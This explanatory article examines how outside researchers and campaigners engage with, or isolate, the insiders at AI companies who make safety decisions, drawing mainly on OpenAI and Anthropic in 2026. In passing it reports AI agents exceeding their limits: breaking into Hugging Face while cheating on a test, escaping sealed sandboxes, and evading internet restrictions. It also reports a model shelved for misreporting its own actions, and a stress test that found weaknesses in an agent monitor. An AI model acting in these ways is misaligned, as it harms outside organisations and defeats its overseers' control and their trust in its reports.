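# Engaging the people inside AI companies who make safety decisions

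## What engagement with AI company insiders means

A small number of people inside AI companies decide when to train a model, when to release or restrict it, and whether to let anyone else inspect it. Engagement with AI company insiders is ongoing contact between these people and outsiders who want to change their decisions or learn what they know. The outsiders include researchers, nonprofits, academics, funders, campaigners and public officials. Most of this contact is with people at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

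One case, from November 2026, involves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company gave them over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. The estimate is rough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR acknowledged some disagreement within its own team.

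METR could publish the finding but could not act on it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Ajeya Cotra, a METR colleague of the investigators, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People inside the company decide whether it agrees and what it then does. One of them, co-founder Sam McCandlish, replied the same day and introduced himself with the words "I lead much of our safety work". His post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, accepted many of METR's conclusions, defended the passages that Anthropic had cut from METR's text and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Someone at METR who believes that the company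 has crossed the threshold now has to decide whether to brief McCandlish, argue with him in public, or leave him alone.

### The setting in 2026

Outsiders like METR have to persuade AI companies because they mostly cannot compel them. No US federal law requires a developer to admit an outside evaluator, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers engage one, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

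According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States*, large developers in California have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require independent audits and incident reporting for what one sponsor called a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It had not become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump stays in office,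 and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Officials have some powers that a nonprofit lacks. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry.

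Those legal actions follow a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents. METR spent six days on site as part of an outside investigation of the first incident, and also took on an investigation of the second.

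On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic brought in a team from METR in October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an arrangement with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics thought it much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.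 The critics have the stronger case, because even an assessor's own announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes the access as not comparable to an employee's. As of early December, Anthropic has given one outside team roughly the access it promised, and OpenAI has begun to do so.

### The terms

An *insider* is anyone who works for an AI developer or helps to govern it. McCandlish is an insider, and so is a member of the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which hears disputes between Transluce and the company. An *outsider* is a person or body that the developer does not employ. METR remains an outsider even while its staff have desks at Anthropic. An outsider is not necessarily independent. For example, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator in September and pays for its evaluation work, and the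 two companies already run a joint business group.

A *safety-relevant decision* is a choice inside a developer that changes the risk its models pose, such as postponing a release after tests show that the model lies to its users. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as the cuts to METR's report. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the cuts a safety measure. He also called the material commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be true, and a reader of the shortened report can't tell how much each one influenced the cuts.

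*Engagement* means ongoing contact with a purpose, rather than a single email. For example, Transluce planned a pilot in which it would send staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December to review the tests the company uses to catch deception and manipulation by its models. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce wants to learn how good the tests are and to tell both OpenAI and the public.

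*Isolation* means refusing insiders cooperation, endorsement or social standing because of where they work. For example, a university group isolates a researcher if it withdraws her seminar invitation after learning that she has joined OpenAI, even though nobody objects to her talk. An evaluator that rejects a contract over a ban on publication is only bargaining, since it would sign a better contract with the same people.

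*Capture* is the process by which an outsider comes to serve the developer's interests instead of their original purpose. For example, an evaluator might drop the harshest paragraph of a report to be sure of testing the next model, and a year later no longer think of writing such a paragraph. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying the full cost of the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company staff. Such incentives are a reason to watch for capture, but METR's published criticism of the same companies is evidence against it.

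### From employment to refusal

Outsiders can be involved with a developer to very different degrees. Employment is the closest form of involvement, and someone who takes a job at the company is no longer an outsider. In a secondment, a university or government office temporarily lends the company a staff member, who does the company's work but keeps their original post.

An embedded evaluator also works inside the company but is employed by an outside body. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier outside testing because embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. The six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic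 Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

In joint research, outsiders and the developer work on a shared technical problem, and the developer is usually the first to use the results. Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models, does something close to this. OpenAI lists it as an embedded assessor, but its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use them to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He is probably right, so the label "embedded" doesn't reliably describe what an outsider is doing.

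Private advice is less demanding for both sides. A developer shows an outsider a draft or a plan, and the outsider comments. The advice can later be made public. METR made recommendations of this sort on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and in October 2025 published the details along with OpenAI's response.

In arm's-length testing, outside testers examine the model but see little of the company. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the testers use their own methods. The tests are often too short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the model's release and got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

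People can criticise AI companies publicly without anyone's permission. Much of this criticism comes from people without access, who work from what the companies publish. For instance, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) attacked the November programme based on the terms that OpenAI and the assessors had announced. Evaluators with access also criticise companies publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its reasons included the sample size and framing of a survey on model use.

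The most distant position is to refuse all dealings with insiders, including meetings, correspondence, and any exchange of data or money. People who take this position can still campaign, go to court or lobby for legislation. They may want to isolate insiders, or they may just have better uses for their time.

This ordering measures closeness, not friendliness, as METR's May review makes clear, and an outsider does not have to keep to one position. METR's list of publications for autumn 2026 shows it working at several distances at once. It published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Eight days later its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. In October, while its embedded team was starting work at Anthropic, METR reported on a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system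 for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in the system. By mid-November METR had agreed to do further work at OpenAI.

Combining roles in this way requires limits on what staff can share internally. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This separation protects the company's secrets but does less for METR's independence, because an organisation with a team inside a company still has something to lose by offending it.

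### Taking a job, dealing with staff, endorsing the company

Arguments about engagement often conflate three questions: whether to take a job at an AI developer, whether to deal with people who work at one, and whether to endorse the company. Engagement, as defined above, concerns the second question. A person can answer the three differently without contradiction.

The Information reported, as Mowshowitz relays it, that OpenAI considered buying the lab Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. Goodfire then agreed to work inside OpenAI. An individual can also refuse one kind of involvement with a company and accept another. Someone who thinks it wrong to help train frontier models has grounds for refusing a job at OpenAI, since the job may consist of doing that. That objection does not settle whether to show an employee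 evidence that a safeguard fails, and if anything, a person who holds it should want the employee to see the evidence.

Endorsement is a public judgement on the company as a whole, and an outsider can withhold it while dealing with the staff every week. For example, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but said in the same article that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

Engagement and endorsement are not perfectly separate, because onlookers draw conclusions from who works with whom. A developer gains trust from being seen with a respected outsider, whatever the outsider thinks of it. OpenAI said that its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, so it was already benefiting somewhat from the four organisations before they had reported anything. Transluce tried to limit this effect by stating in its announcement that embedded assessments cannot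 replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and that it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. A reader who sees only the headline will miss both statements. Lending credibility in this way is a real drawback of engaging with insiders and belongs in the decision whether to do so, but accepting it is still different from endorsing the company.

Another reason to distinguish insiders from their employers is that the two can disagree, and an outsider who treats everyone at a company as its spokesperson will overlook those who do. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. Outside evaluators share this worry. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of company information. Two of them said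 they believed the cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

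## Finding out who decides

An outsider who wants to change a safety-relevant decision first has to find out who makes it. Job titles are a poor guide, because a head of safety may only give advice, while a little-known researcher may choose the training method that causes the problem. The companies publish part of the answer in their safety frameworks, and outsiders have to learn the rest from news reports, employees' public statements and their own questions. Outsiders can learn a lot about OpenAI, because it published a fairly detailed procedure and then spent much of 2026 reorganizing the people who carry it out.

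### The decisions that matter

The earliest chance to reduce a model's risk comes when a company decides whether to start or pause a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI began a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

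A company also has to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Test scores alone don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because the people deciding also weigh how far they trust the tests. In August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, then its upcoming model. The assessment was preliminary, but OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did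 not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

Approving a release is the most visible decision, but approving internal use can matter as much. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had the model. The framework accordingly covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

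Staff also have to choose safeguards against malicious users and against a model that causes harm on its own, and sometimes decide whether to weaken them. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An outsider with good evidence about the rival's safeguards could affect that decision.

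Other choices determine how well people can supervise a model later. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff or monitoring software can read this text for signs of trouble. Some training methods make the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI lists faithful, readable reasoning among the possible safeguards against a model that acts on its own, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks during training on whether staff can still monitor a model. The framework does not name anyone who chooses the training methods.

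Someone inside the company also decides what outsiders may see. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published test results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic made a similar decision when it cut material from METR's report in November. OpenAI also brings in outside testers when it judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

### Who decides on paper

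The table shows how OpenAI divides these powers under version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025.

| Role | Who holds it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards | Write a report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards |
| Advises | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company | Judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient; ask for more tests or an outside expert's opinion; recommend what to do |
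| Decides | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Accept or reject the recommendation; accept any remaining risk; approve or refuse release |
| Can overrule | The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions, demand information, reverse a decision or order a different course |

The advisers depend on the person they advise, because the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. OpenAI also states that its leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A member can therefore persuade the group without changing the decision. An outsider should also ask whether the chief executive has designated someone else, because that person would have the final say on releases.

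This procedure may be out of date. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. The company's account of 18 November still gives the advisory group and the board committee their roles, but it describes review by the group only as something that may happen. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

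Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have assigned safety decisions differently. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on capability thresholds. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on councils to approve the response to a dangerous capability but did not name their members. An outsider should check the current text of both policies before using these titles to decide whom to approach.

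### Who decides in practice

Other people make many of the choices that determine a model's risk before it reaches the advisory group. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, has described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and getting it to keep working when a task gets difficult. The researchers who design the training presumably set that balance, months before anyone reviews the finished model. The reviewers can then approve the model, refuse it or ask for more work. An outsider who has found a way to improve both at once would do better to take it to a researcher on the training team than to the chief executive.

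The people who control computing power also have more influence than the table suggests. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in August that training runs had to meet new security requirements, and that until they did, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Someone with that power can stop a risky experiment without waiting for a formal decision about release. In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every job in which an AI agent acts now needs an approved safety case, so whoever approves those cases may be worth knowing.

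Senior executives can also become more or less involved without any change to the formal procedure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a source who said that co-founder Greg Brockman was getting involved at every level of the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Brockman said in July that he had concentrated on computing power and building models the year before. An outsider who looked only at the framework would not think to ask about him, though none of this proves that he decides safety questions.

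Outsiders cannot easily tell when an executive has rejected safety advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendations. Employees can request a summary of a recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An employee with no formal role in the decision may therefore know whether the chief executive followed the advice, but could lose their job for passing that on.

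### OpenAI's disappearing safety teams

A contact can lose their authority within months. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, who ran the team, quit in 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and later dissolved another, AGI Readiness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

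In September 2024 Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team, meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later broke up the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". By August 2026 he had left, so someone who had spent two years cultivating him as a contact would no longer have been talking to an OpenAI employee.

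The Preparedness team is a more disputed case, and a more important one, because its job was to assess whether models could cause catastrophes. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on company-wide changes. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. OpenAI made Jain his interim replacement and placed the safety department under Glaese, but kept the post of head of preparedness (Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. After about five months in charge, Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

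OpenAI denies the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists, but they agree that separate senior people are now responsible for the main risks. An outsider with a warning about catastrophic risk used to have one obvious person to contact, but now the right contact depends on the type of risk.

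The change may not have weakened safety work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He could be right, since a separate team can write good assessments that the people building the models ignore. But even if he is, an outsider's contacts from before the merger may no longer have influence. These examples all come from OpenAI and don't show how often the same thing happens at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Still, an outsider who relied on a single senior safety person for access to OpenAI would have had to start again several times since 2024.

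### Ten people on the inside

The insiders who most want to help may have very little power. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a company in a hurry that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take seriously the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. About ten employees are really worried about it. They can gather evidence of the danger, introduce safety measures, and do research towards models that people could trust with more responsibility.

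Shlegeris assumes that staff at this company can mostly do what they like as long as they do not get in anyone's way. The ten have little political capital, so tolerating them has to be easier for the company than firing them. This limits them to cheap measures that cause little friction. If a measure makes a colleague's work harder, the company will drop it. The ten can still build something complicated if their own team handles the complications.

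He concludes that ten such people are much better than none, and that outsiders can make them more effective. During the risky period, many more people who worry about catastrophe will be outside the company than inside it. They can do research in advance that the ten could adopt on a small budget. The best approach also depends on the competition. If one careless company is far ahead, more careful rivals should perhaps work on safety research that the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced, insiders at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and let others do research for the public.

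In comments on the post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter whom others call Zac objected that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources of safety-concerned staff". Part of the disagreement was about computing power. Shlegeris had sometimes imagined the ten with 3% of the company's total. The commenter who had persuaded him to use that figure reasoned that ten people would be 1% of roughly 1,000 researchers, and that they might get more than 1% of the computing power because some of their projects would obviously be reasonable. Another commenter, Rohin, also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, arguing that the company would value this work less than its other research. According to another reply, 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment before breaking that promise, because the promise was for 20% of the computing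 power the company had at the time, spread over four years.

Rohin did not think this difference mattered much, since 0.3% would be enough for useful work. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone's work harder, because even getting information from another team means bothering people. He made a partial exception for reviewing what the company's own AI systems had already done, which would cause only a little disruption. One commenter replied that he was generalising too much from Google, where production systems are unusually complicated. Others worried that the company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who raise concerns about misalignment, or move its most important project to a small trusted group.

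The objectors are probably right about friction. OpenAI's measures in August 2026 included monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and many researchers had to stop work. It took senior executives to impose these measures, after a serious security incident, and ten junior employees could not have done it. Shlegeris was describing a company whose leaders don't care about the problem, so this doesn't refute him, but it does affect how an outsider should use a sympathetic contact. In normal times, the contact can probably introduce only a nearly finished proposal that needs little from other teams. A proposal that demands more needs an executive's support, and the contact may help most by explaining which executive to approach and when.

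### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much an outsider can learn from public sources. The company had planned to launch the model in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra that could do more complicated tasks without help. Release was days or weeks away, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem behind the decision during internal tests (Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*). The Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September, a day before the company's annual developer conference.

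The reasons are public too. Jain told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to going ahead without permission, even using outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was better at persisting with difficult tasks, but Jain said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI also told reporters that the decision was separate from its pause in training the week before, which came after an agent found a way around its internet restrictions.

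It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it but did not claim to have made it, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it only to the company. If OpenAI followed version 2 of its framework, Altman or someone he designated refused the release, probably on the advisory group's recommendation. This is an inference from the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting at the time.

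The framework might not have been the relevant procedure. It mainly covers dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI did not mention a capability threshold when it explained the decision. But a model that is highly capable in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and deception in tests weakens the claim that those safeguards work. The advisory group may have reviewed the model on that basis. Or Jain's department may have applied a separate standard for product releases and settled the matter before the group met.

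These accounts also leave out what the advisory group recommended, whether the board committee took part, whether anyone argued for release, and whether an outside evaluator saw the results. Jasper Jackson, a journalist at Transformer, called the decision "seemingly unilateral". In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), he gave OpenAI credit for it but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Jain spoke only about public release, so it is also unclear whether employees could keep using the model. OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base, and by 26 October it had published safety documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. An outsider could usefully ask the company whether Terra shares that base and who judged that it met the bar.

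An outsider who wanted to influence the next such decision could therefore reasonably start with Jain, who at least knew the test results and the standard the model failed. But persuading Jain might not be enough.

### Questions that help to locate a decision

An outsider can look for answers to the following questions in public documents first and then ask a contact, who may not be free to answer all of them.

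- What exactly is the decision, and when will it be too late to change it? For GPT-6.1 Astra, the choice of training method came long before the choice about release.
- Who writes the report that the decision-maker reads? At OpenAI, evidence that never gets into the reports on capabilities and safeguards may not reach the advisory group.
- Who can stop the work alone, and who can only recommend stopping it?
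- Who would have to give up computing power, staff time or a launch date? That person may be able to block a measure that everyone else supports.
- Who made the last decision of this kind, and did they follow the advice they received?
- Has the contact's job, manager or team changed in the past six months? If so, who does the old work now?
- Could the contact introduce the measure without anyone else's help? If not, the contact should be able to name the first person who would have to agree.

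## Whether to engage insiders or isolate them

Once outsiders know who influences a decision, they still have to choose whether to deal with that person. People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about this, sometimes in personal terms. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI responded on X with the word "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

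Most of the written arguments are about people who take jobs at AI companies, as Carlsmith did. Only some of these arguments also apply to outsiders who talk to company staff but don't work there.

### The case for engagement

The argument for engagement has four premises:

1. A few people make the decisions that most affect how dangerous a company's models are.
2. Some of those people would decide differently if they had better evidence or heard better arguments.
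3. Outsiders need contact with them to supply either.
4. If worried outsiders refuse contact, insiders will hear mostly from colleagues who are less worried.

The conclusion is that at least some worried outsiders should keep dealing with insiders. Even if all four premises are true, this follows only if the contact does more good than harm, which supporters of isolation deny.

The first premise is formally true, but executives are less free than their titles suggest. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, both had Chinese competitors, and both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*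 (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who holds back alone loses. An outsider could therefore persuade an executive completely and see no change. Engagement is more likely to work on decisions that a company can make alone without losing out to rivals, such as shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is harder to judge whether outsiders can change insiders' minds. Altman, long a leading proponent of fast development, said in July that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". He said this just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which he called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", as Axios reported. The breach seems to have affected him more than years of outside argument. Such arguments could still matter, because an executive who has already heard a workable proposal can adopt it quickly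 after a shock.

Outsiders would have to talk to some insiders to find out whether they can be persuaded. A commenter on *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post on the online forum of the effective altruism (EA) movement, described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party. The developer put the chance of an AI disaster at 50%, worked on making models more capable, and did not seem to have thought much about safety. One party conversation is weak evidence about anyone else, but a person in that position is either easy to persuade or very practised at ignoring the problem.

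Outsiders can also reach insiders without meeting them, because company staff read public reports and criticism. Direct contact matters more when the evidence is unsafe to publish, such as the details of a working attack on a safeguard. It also lets outsiders hear how insiders respond. Another commenter on the forum post argued that open-ended questions reveal little about whether someone is acting in good faith. They preferred to tell AI company staff, politely, that their work seemed harmful, and to judge them partly by their replies. They thought that people who suspected wrongdoing at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after a huge fraud, could have learned a lot by confronting its employees. This is a good reason for contact, but only for outsiders who are willing to be blunt.

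The fourth premise assumes that an organisation's beliefs depend on who is talking inside it. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a company will take the danger more seriously if an employee keeps explaining it persuasively. The commenter also thought that colleagues might listen more readily to engineers working on model capabilities than to safety staff, whom they expect to worry.

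At some companies, employees who worry about AI risk already have many colleagues who share their concern. In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. If outsiders stopped talking to Anthropic's staff, worried employees there would still have colleagues who knew about the risk. Cutting off contact is more likely to isolate worried employees at a company where few people share their concern, but outsiders may also find it harder to get a meeting there.

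The forum post went further than defending contact and asked effective altruists not to criticise people for taking safety jobs at large AI companies. An outsider who doesn't know someone well can't see why they took the job, and people respond badly to unsolicited advice. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so the author wanted everyone who is trying in good faith to stay on good terms.

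Many readers disagreed. One pointed out that nobody waits for an invitation before telling a friend not to drive drunk. Another argued that a company can call a job "safety" when it mainly makes the company money, so the label doesn't show that the employee has weighed the objections. These replies justify criticizing insiders, but not cutting them off. The second critic favored only partial isolation, and was willing to trade with people who work on making AI more capable and take their advice, but not to give them the trust and support that members of the movement get.

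Another argument for engagement is that shame affects only people who care what the critics think. A shaming campaign would most affect companies whose founders and staff worry about AI risk, and if it slowed them down, rivals who worry less could take the lead. Similarly, a researcher with many friends in AI safety might turn down a job to keep them, and the company would then hire someone without such friends. For companies, the argument depends on the worried ones using a lead to be careful, and it has looked weaker since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

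Ellen accepts the drawback of discouraging individuals from joining developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the work people do. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join them. If respected organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, he argues, a whole community would realise that it might need to start restricting the work. His argument depends on many organisations acting together. A single university group that withdraws one invitation will annoy the speaker and probably have little other effect.

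### The case for isolation

Supporters of isolation argue that contact can do harm even if every conversation goes well. They say contact lends companies credibility, helps them recruit, obscures who is responsible for the danger, and has failed whenever people have tried it.

Ellen calls the first problem safety-washing. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to attract idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, and credibility from outsiders helps in the same way. One commenter replied that if worried people stayed away, the safety-washing would happen anyway, "just marginally less effectively". That is true of outsiders whom the company can easily replace, but less true of METR. Anthropic also works with Accenture, but a consultancy's name is unlikely to reassure people who worry about losing control of AI, so Anthropic would lose some credibility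 if METR refused to work with it.

Ellen directed his complaint about recruitment at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. Its job board listed posts at AI companies, including some that Ellen thought would help them grow commercially, and described them as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. After he complained privately, the charity removed one listing. It replied to his post that working at an AI company can be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety roles, and that it had published long articles on the drawbacks. Ellen answered that people click through to an application without reading those articles. He has a point about the job board, and his suggestion of linking to the warnings beside each job would have been easy to adopt. But an outsider who briefs a company's staff on a faulty safeguard is not advertising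 its jobs, so this objection applies much less to ordinary contact.

He gives several other reasons against doing safety research at these companies, and they carry over unevenly:

- Methods for inspecting and controlling models also help to turn them into products, and research on a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it. Both problems can arise when an outsider does joint research with a company.
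- Managers can order employees to do work they never signed up for. They can't do this to an outsider.
- Safety researchers will never catch up with the growing complexity of the models. If so, technical help is useless wherever it comes from, and the only reason left to talk to insiders is to persuade them to stop.

The objection about responsibility is that if campaigners warn that a technology could kill everyone and then socialise happily with the people building it, the public may conclude that they don't mean it. One commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) argued that someone who can't bring themselves to call the builders enemies will not convince anyone that they are as worried as they say. Some people want to go further and make work on AGI morally shameful, as campaigners have tried to do with other harmful industries.

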